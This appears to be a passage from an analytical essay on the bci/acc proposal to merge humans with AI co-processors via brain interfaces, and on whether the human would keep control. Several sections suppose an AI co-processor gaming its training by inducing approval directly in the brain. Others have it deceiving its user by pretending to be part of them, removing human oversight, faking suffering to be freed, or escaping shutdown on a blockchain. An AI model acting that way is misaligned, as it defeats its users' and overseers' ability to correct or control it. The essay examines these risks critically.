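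Their reply shows that the brain as a whole handles far more than 10 bits per second, but not that deliberate thought does. Whether the 10-bit figure matters for bci/acc depends on what the co-processor would exchange with the brain. If it receives finished thoughts and sends back finished answers, 10 bits per second may be nearly enough in one direction, and speech already provides that. If it works like another region of the brain, exchanging half-formed ideas and images before the person is aware of them, the figure does not apply, because it measures what comes out of the brain, not what passes between its parts. McConaghy needs the second kind of co-processor, which nobody yet knows how to build.

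McConaghy's idea of sending mental pictures falls in between. People take in pictures much faster than they can describe them, so a link that wrote images to the brain, or read them from it, could save time even if the person didn't make decisions any faster.

### Would the human half hold the pair back?

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that "merging" with AI usually amounts to faster interaction. A BCI lets a person give an AI feedback or inspect its workings more quickly, but a person at a keyboard can do both. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising AI, that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Using METR's doubling time as a rough guide, a twofold advantage would last 3.6 months, a tenfold advantage a year, and a thousandfold advantage three years.

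This argument works well against a fixed device. McConaghy could answer that the co-processor would keep improving, and could even run the same AI models as its rivals. The silicon half would then keep up, but the brain would not change, and niplav expects it to become the bottleneck once AI is better than people at most parts of a task. The AI would have to wait for the person and translate increasingly alien ideas into human concepts.

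Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how severely the brain could limit the speed of a brain and co-processor working together. Suppose the brain has to do a fraction h of some work, and the co-processor does the rest s times as fast as the brain could. The pair is then 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast as the brain alone. If the brain does 5 percent of the work, the pair can never be more than 20 times as fast, however powerful the co-processor becomes. If an independent AI is 1,000 times as fast as a person, a pair with an equally fast co-processor reaches half that speed only if the brain does no more than about 0.1 percent of the work.

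The formula assumes that the brain and the co-processor take turns. The brain would cause less delay if it set goals and checked results while the co-processor kept working, but it would also contribute less. Shulman thinks the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI research would rapidly improve the AI while the brain stayed much the same. After that, the pair would basically be an AI system.

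Rutt raised the same problem with McConaghy. He suggested that AIs tied to humans might fall far behind independent ones, leaving people in control of only the weaker AIs. McConaghy agreed that this was a real risk and called the outcome an open question, but he had two reasons for hope.

One reason people with brain interfaces might keep pace with AI is that humans currently control all the resources. An AI that has only just reached human level will probably not own much, although it may trick people into giving it more. People with co-processors would therefore have a head start, which would grow with the number of people who had them.

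But the people who control the resources are already spending them on independent AI. McConaghy mentioned Meta's purchase of 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which at around $25,000 each would cost almost $9 billion, about 35 times what Merge raised. Companies will presumably keep investing in whatever works best, so this head start lasts only if people with brain interfaces are already competitive for some other reason.

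McConaghy's other reason is that people understand context that nobody has written down for a machine. He said 10 or 20 engineers can design a chip with 20 billion transistors in three months, but only because people and software work together. METR's recent tests suggest that people still have some advantage of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

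Human judgment is therefore still valuable in late 2026. However, the chip designers contribute theirs through ordinary screens and keyboards, so their success is a good reason to keep people involved in AI's work but little reason to give them brain implants.

Chess has the same limitation as a precedent. Rutt recalled that for about 18 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer together could reliably beat any computer playing alone. McConaghy agreed that a similar period might give people time. Human-computer teams did have an advantage in a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, where they did better than the strongest machines on their own. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. It is harder to say when the advantage ended, and the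 18 years is Rutt's own figure.

Today's best chess programs are so strong that a human partner has little to add. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* describes this as a general pattern, in which humans are best in each field at first, then humans and AI together, then AI alone. Rutt suggested that the middle period might last 1.8 years instead of 18 because computers now improve much faster. BCIs could lengthen that period by making the partnership closer, but they would have to be ready before it ended.

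### Enhancing a few people early

Some people who doubt that BCIs can keep everyone competitive still see a use for them. A small number of greatly enhanced researchers might solve alignment before ASI arrives, and then nobody would need to keep pace with it. Shulman thinks that if BCIs help at all, they will do so mainly by improving early decisions of this kind.

This plan could work with less advanced technology. It requires perhaps a few dozen volunteers instead of millions of customers, and they do not need a co-processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain. Supporters argue that the best researchers contribute far more than good ones, so even a moderate improvement on today's best could matter a great deal. An alignment method that works also stays useful, whereas people competing with AI would have to renew their advantage every few months.

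The enhancement still has to come first, and Shulman doubts it will achieve much before AGI. The former neuroscience student who commented on *We have to Upgrade* thought it would be easier to gain time than to speed up the research, and wanted a delay of about 20 years, which McConaghy has ruled out.

The two plans also differ on who should get the devices. niplav warns that BCIs would speed up work on more capable AI as well as on alignment, and so would bring no overall benefit unless they also made people wiser. A company could avoid this by supplying only alignment researchers. McConaghy wants mass adoption because he thinks a good chunk of humanity has to be competitive, but that would give everyone who builds AI the same boost.

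Shulman mentions that BCIs could also be useful without making anyone smarter. If a BCI could show whether a person was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could use it to prove that they were keeping to a treaty on AGI. This would help with McConaghy's objection that one country might defect from a slowdown. But both heads of state would have to agree to be tested, and nobody has built a machine that can reliably detect lies.

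## Would the human stay in charge?

Keeping pace with ASI would not help people much if their co-processors made the decisions. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy proposes to avoid this by starting with a co-processor too weak to take over. The brain would correct it continuously, and it would get more power only after the bandwidth between them had risen.

### Training by one brain

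McConaghy compares this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to make chatbots helpful. In a typical version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. In McConaghy's version, the training never stops, and all the feedback comes directly from one person's brain. If the co-processor proposed selling the person's house, for example, it might detect their unease before they put it into words, and drop the idea.

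The co-processor would learn what its user wants instead of what a company's raters prefer on average, and the user could correct mistakes while they were still small. Although otherwise sceptical, niplav thinks a BCI might let a person follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice if the AI is hiding something.

But RLHF trains a system to do what its teacher approves of, so the result is only as good as the teacher's judgment. Suppose checking work takes a brain as much effort as doing it. A brain that did nothing but check could then cover a fifth of the work of a co-processor five times as powerful as itself, and 0.1 percent of the work of one 1,000 times as powerful. Checking is often easier, so the brain might cover more than this. More bandwidth would not help much because the brain would receive more work to check but be no better at checking it.

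McConaghy expects the brain to control the co-processor until the two are equally powerful, or perhaps until the co-processor is two or five times as powerful. His growth path continues to 1,000 times, so at least the last 200-fold increase would happen after the point where he expects that control to hold. At that stage, he thinks the intelligence that emerges on the silicon side may still feel like part of the person, or it may feel like their child, open to guidance but largely independent. He hopes that years of close contact will keep it loyal. They might, since children often keep their parents' values, but a loyal co-processor could still be outside the person's control, as adult children are outside their parents' control.

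A brain interface also creates a problem that ordinary RLHF does not have. A chatbot can influence its raters only through its answers, but a co-processor that writes to the brain could produce the feeling of approval directly. If training rewards approval, this is an easy shortcut even for a co-processor that isn't hostile, and the user would feel pleased with the result.

### Does merging assume an aligned AI?

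One of niplav's objections is that an unaligned AI has a reason to remove its human partner's influence, because it can pursue almost any goal more reliably if nobody can interfere. So merging is safe only if the AI is already aligned, and then people don't need the merger to align it. Carl Shulman calls linking to an AGI superfluous for the same reason.

niplav assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning that it pushes its goal as far as it can. Real systems may be less single-minded, which would weaken the objection. But McConaghy would still need some reason to expect a co-processor that disagrees with its user to give way.

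His reason is that the co-processor would not begin as an independent AI. McConaghy writes in his slides, "Align the AI while growing it". At first, with a tenth of the brain's power, the co-processor would be too weak to take over, and by the time it was strong enough, its user would have shaped its goals for years. This is a good answer if the co-processor starts without goals of its own. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, which proposes a very similar scheme, makes this a requirement. The implant should be an "accessory cortex" that starts almost blank and fills with the person's own experiences and thoughts, rather than an autonomous AI or a large language model.

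McConaghy needs a co-processor that is both competitive and shaped by its user. A blank one would have only one person's life to learn from, while today's leading models have learned from a large part of everything people have written, so it would probably spend years being bad at the things ASI is good at. A company could make it competitive immediately by installing an existing model, but that model would come with whatever tendencies its developers had given it. The user would then find it harder to shape, and niplav's objection would apply again.

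The design of the co-processor matters too. In a 2015 survey quoted by a commenter on niplav's essay, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggest that people might keep their values if the extension worked like the brain and joined it gradually. Software that works very differently could change how the original brain works, and even small differences might lead to what they call "cyborg values". They also mention Nick Bostrom's speculation that people who let such modules change their values could outcompete people who refused. Competition could also weaken supervision. Unless something goes wrong, a user who lets the co-processor act without asking will get more done than one who checks its plans.

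niplav also complains that people who talk about merging rarely explain what it means. niplav found no clear public account, and worked through several possibilities instead. The person might rate outcomes that the AI proposes, take over its long-term planning while it handles the short term, or overrule its decisions. All of these are still just faster interaction, and if no form of human feedback makes an AI safe, faster feedback won't either.

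McConaghy's later account is more specific, because he says how the partnership should start and when the co-processor should get more power. His best argument that it would offer more than faster interaction is that the person and the co-processor would share unfinished thoughts. But he does not explain which brain signals would count as a correction, or how the co-processor would tell a considered objection from a bad mood. People also want incompatible things. Someone who craves a cigarette but wants to quit would send conflicting feedback, and the co-processor would have to choose which to follow.

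### A way into the brain

Rutt asked about a different danger, that ASIs might use BCIs to hack humans. He was combining two of McConaghy's own points, that hackers usually get in by fooling people and that a machine should have a fast link to the brain. An AI that can use only words and images has to persuade people, but one that can stimulate their neurons might be able to make them do anything.

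McConaghy replied that much more information would pass between the brain and its co-processor than between the co-processor and the outside world, so the user would have the most influence over it. He also thinks that if the co-processor is part of the user, it makes no sense to say it is hacking them. But he conceded that the co-processor might only pretend to be part of the user and get into the brain by deceiving it.

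The concession is more persuasive than the reply, because a fast link to the brain does not make a slower link to the internet safe. A one-megabyte malicious program takes eight seconds to arrive over a one-megabit-per-second connection, and once it has taken over the co-processor, it can use the fast link. The outside connection would probably also be busy. Rutt imagined people's co-processors arranging lunches and medical appointments among themselves, and worried that a hostile superintelligence might emerge from this traffic when the agents were already attached to people's brains.

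Limiting what the device can write may not be enough. niplav argues that even a few bits sent to a small area could be dangerous, because brain areas are not isolated from one another. People have also had a long time to evolve defences against liars, but no time to evolve them against an opponent that acts on their neurons.

A read-only device avoids this danger because it cannot stimulate the brain. An AI could still use it to learn about the user's psychology, and could manipulate the user through what they see. niplav gives the example of an AI that alters its own workings so that a person inspecting them finds apparent evidence that it is suffering and should be set free. This could also happen with an ordinary screen.

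The silent messaging that McConaghy hopes will make BCIs popular is fairly safe by this standard, because it doesn't write to the brain. But his scheme becomes riskier as it gets closer to its goal, because a co-processor that works as part of a person's mind has to send its results back somehow. His slides list both reading and writing among the attractions of optogenetics.

### Would it still be you?

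McConaghy's reply to Rutt depends on the co-processor becoming part of its user. He points out that a bicycle comes to feel like part of its rider, and a keyboard like part of a fast typist. A co-processor might well feel the same. But a bicycle feels like part of the rider because it does what the rider wants and never makes plans of its own. The feeling therefore shows that a tool responds well, but not who would be in charge if the tool could think.

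Elon Musk has a similar idea, which Tim Urban describes in a 2017 essay that niplav quotes. Musk hopes to add AI as a "tertiary layer" to the brain's older emotional (limbic) system and its cortex. People say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is. In the same way, when the AI solved a problem, its user would feel that they had solved it, and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being in two minds. Urban at first found this hard to accept because he kept picturing a separate voice in his head, but he later accepted it. niplav replies that the limbic system is a poor comparison because it isn't an agent with its own goals that plans better than the cortex.

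McConaghy's method of supervision relies on the brain to notice when the co-processor goes wrong and correct it. But if Musk is right that merging would make every suggestion feel like the user's own idea, manipulation would feel like changing one's mind, and the user would have little reason to object.

The last step of McConaghy's plan removes the supervisor. He imagines someone dying at 90 with a co-processor 1,000 times as powerful as their brain. The brain dies, which he compares to clipping a fingernail, and the silicon side carries on as the same person. He considers this step optional and admits that it raises many philosophical questions. He also concedes that the silicon side will insist it is the person whether or not this is true.

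That concession makes its testimony worthless as evidence. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the silicon side is the same person by

P(it makes the claim | same person) / P(it makes the claim | someone else).

If it would make the claim in either case, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. It need not be lying. Turner and Schneider (2020) point out in *Could You Merge With AI?* that a duplicate with all of someone's memories would sincerely believe it was that person.

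*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* proposes a test in which doctors would sedate the brain, leave the implant running, and ask the implant whether its experience had changed. This could show that the implant can think and talk without the brain. But it cannot show that the person would survive, because only the implant would be answering.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who co-wrote *Could You Merge With AI?*, argues that the person would probably die. In an op-ed for the *Financial Times*, she discusses a Greg Egan story in which everyone receives a "jewel" at birth, a chip that learns to imitate its owner's brain. The jewel runs separately alongside the living brain. Schneider finds it implausible that the owner's consciousness would move into the jewel when a surgeon removed the brain. She thinks people who chose the operation would more likely be killing themselves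 by accident.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber is more hopeful about gradual change. He argues that an object lasts over time because its earlier states cause its later ones. A tree can survive the gradual replacement of all its cells because the tree at each stage produces most of the tree at the next. Replacing every cell at once would produce a new tree. Weber thinks people could likewise survive the slow replacement of their neurons with silicon ones, even if they could not survive a scan that builds a copy elsewhere.

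McConaghy's plan is gradual, but it does not replace any neurons. The co-processor grows beside a brain that stays whole until it dies, which looks more like Egan's jewel than Weber's tree. McConaghy could answer that the jewel only copies the brain, while the co-processor would do new work and exchange thoughts with the brain all day. If the two had become one mind, losing the brain might be like surviving a small stroke. But the brain might supply 0.1 percent of the computing power and still be the only part that felt anything, so computing power is a poor measure of what makes someone who they are.

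Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks a silicon system that exactly reproduced the workings of a brain would probably be conscious. He points out that this would not settle whether it was the same person, because an identical twin is also conscious but is a different person. He leans towards thinking people could survive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try a version that destroyed the brain. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make companies tell customers about this disagreement, much as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

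If the silicon side is not the person, that also matters to everyone else, because the plan ends with an independent ASI that has a dead human's money, passwords and reputation.

### Who else could control the co-processor?

Even a co-processor that never developed goals of its own could serve someone other than its user. McConaghy thinks privacy is the biggest obstacle to mass adoption of implants. Thoughts that are now almost perfectly private would pass through many layers of hardware and software, and a government, company or criminal could intercept them at any layer. People who worry about this want to protect cognitive liberty, a person's right to keep their thoughts private and free from interference.

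According to a 2020 argument that niplav cites, brain-computer interfaces could make dictatorships permanent, which would be worse than spying. Dictatorships often fall because citizens or officials secretly turn against them. Devices that read attitudes could expose dissent before anyone acted on it, and devices that write to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them. Such a regime would be safe from its own people, and nuclear weapons could protect it from other countries. Since democracies would still collapse now and then but dictatorships would not, more and more of the world would live under dictatorship.

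On this argument, the risk of permanent global totalitarianism by this route is about 1 percent over a century. That estimate multiplies a 70 percent chance that the necessary devices become popular, a 30 percent chance that some government uses them to control its people, a 5 percent chance that such rule spreads worldwide, a 90 percent chance that it reaches everyone, and a 90 percent chance that it lasts (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0085). These numbers are rough guesses, and devices that decode speech or move a cursor are far from being able to control loyalty. But bci/acc is an attempt to make the necessary devices popular soon, which would raise the first probability.

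The supplier of a co-processor could control its user without reading their mind. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* compares suddenly removing a well-established implant to causing a stroke, because the person would lose abilities they had handed over to it. A supplier that could switch off the co-processor would therefore have enormous power over its user, and could raise the price or change the terms whenever it liked.

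McConaghy answers these dangers with his slogan "Not your keys, not your thoughts". A cryptographic key is a secret number, and whoever has the key to some bitcoins can spend them.

Keys could protect stored brain data well. If a user encrypted their recorded memories, neither a company that kept the files nor a thief who stole them could read them. Keys could also protect messages on their way to a friend, and let an implant reject software updates that its user had not signed. Spreading the data and computing over many independent machines would make it harder for any one supplier to cut the user off.

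But neurons do not encrypt their signals. The implant has to pick up a thought in readable form before any software can encrypt it, so a compromised implant could copy the thought first. It could also write to the brain without needing the key to the user's files. The co-processor is even harder to secure, because it can't use memories that it can't read. It would need access to the keys, so encryption would not protect the user's memories from the co-processor.

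Keys also offer little protection against force or fraud. A government could jail people until they handed over their keys, or ban every device that did not report to it. Fraudsters could ask people for their keys, as Kevin Mitnick asked for passwords.

McConaghy wants to go further for people whose minds run entirely on silicon. He writes in his slides, "For sovereignty, it will all be on-chain", meaning that a blockchain would run these minds and nobody could switch them off. Such people would need this protection because machines depend on outside support such as power grids, as Coseru (2024) points out in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*. But McConaghy thinks a hostile ASI on a blockchain would also be impossible to unplug. The same would be true of a co-processor that turned against its user after moving to a blockchain.
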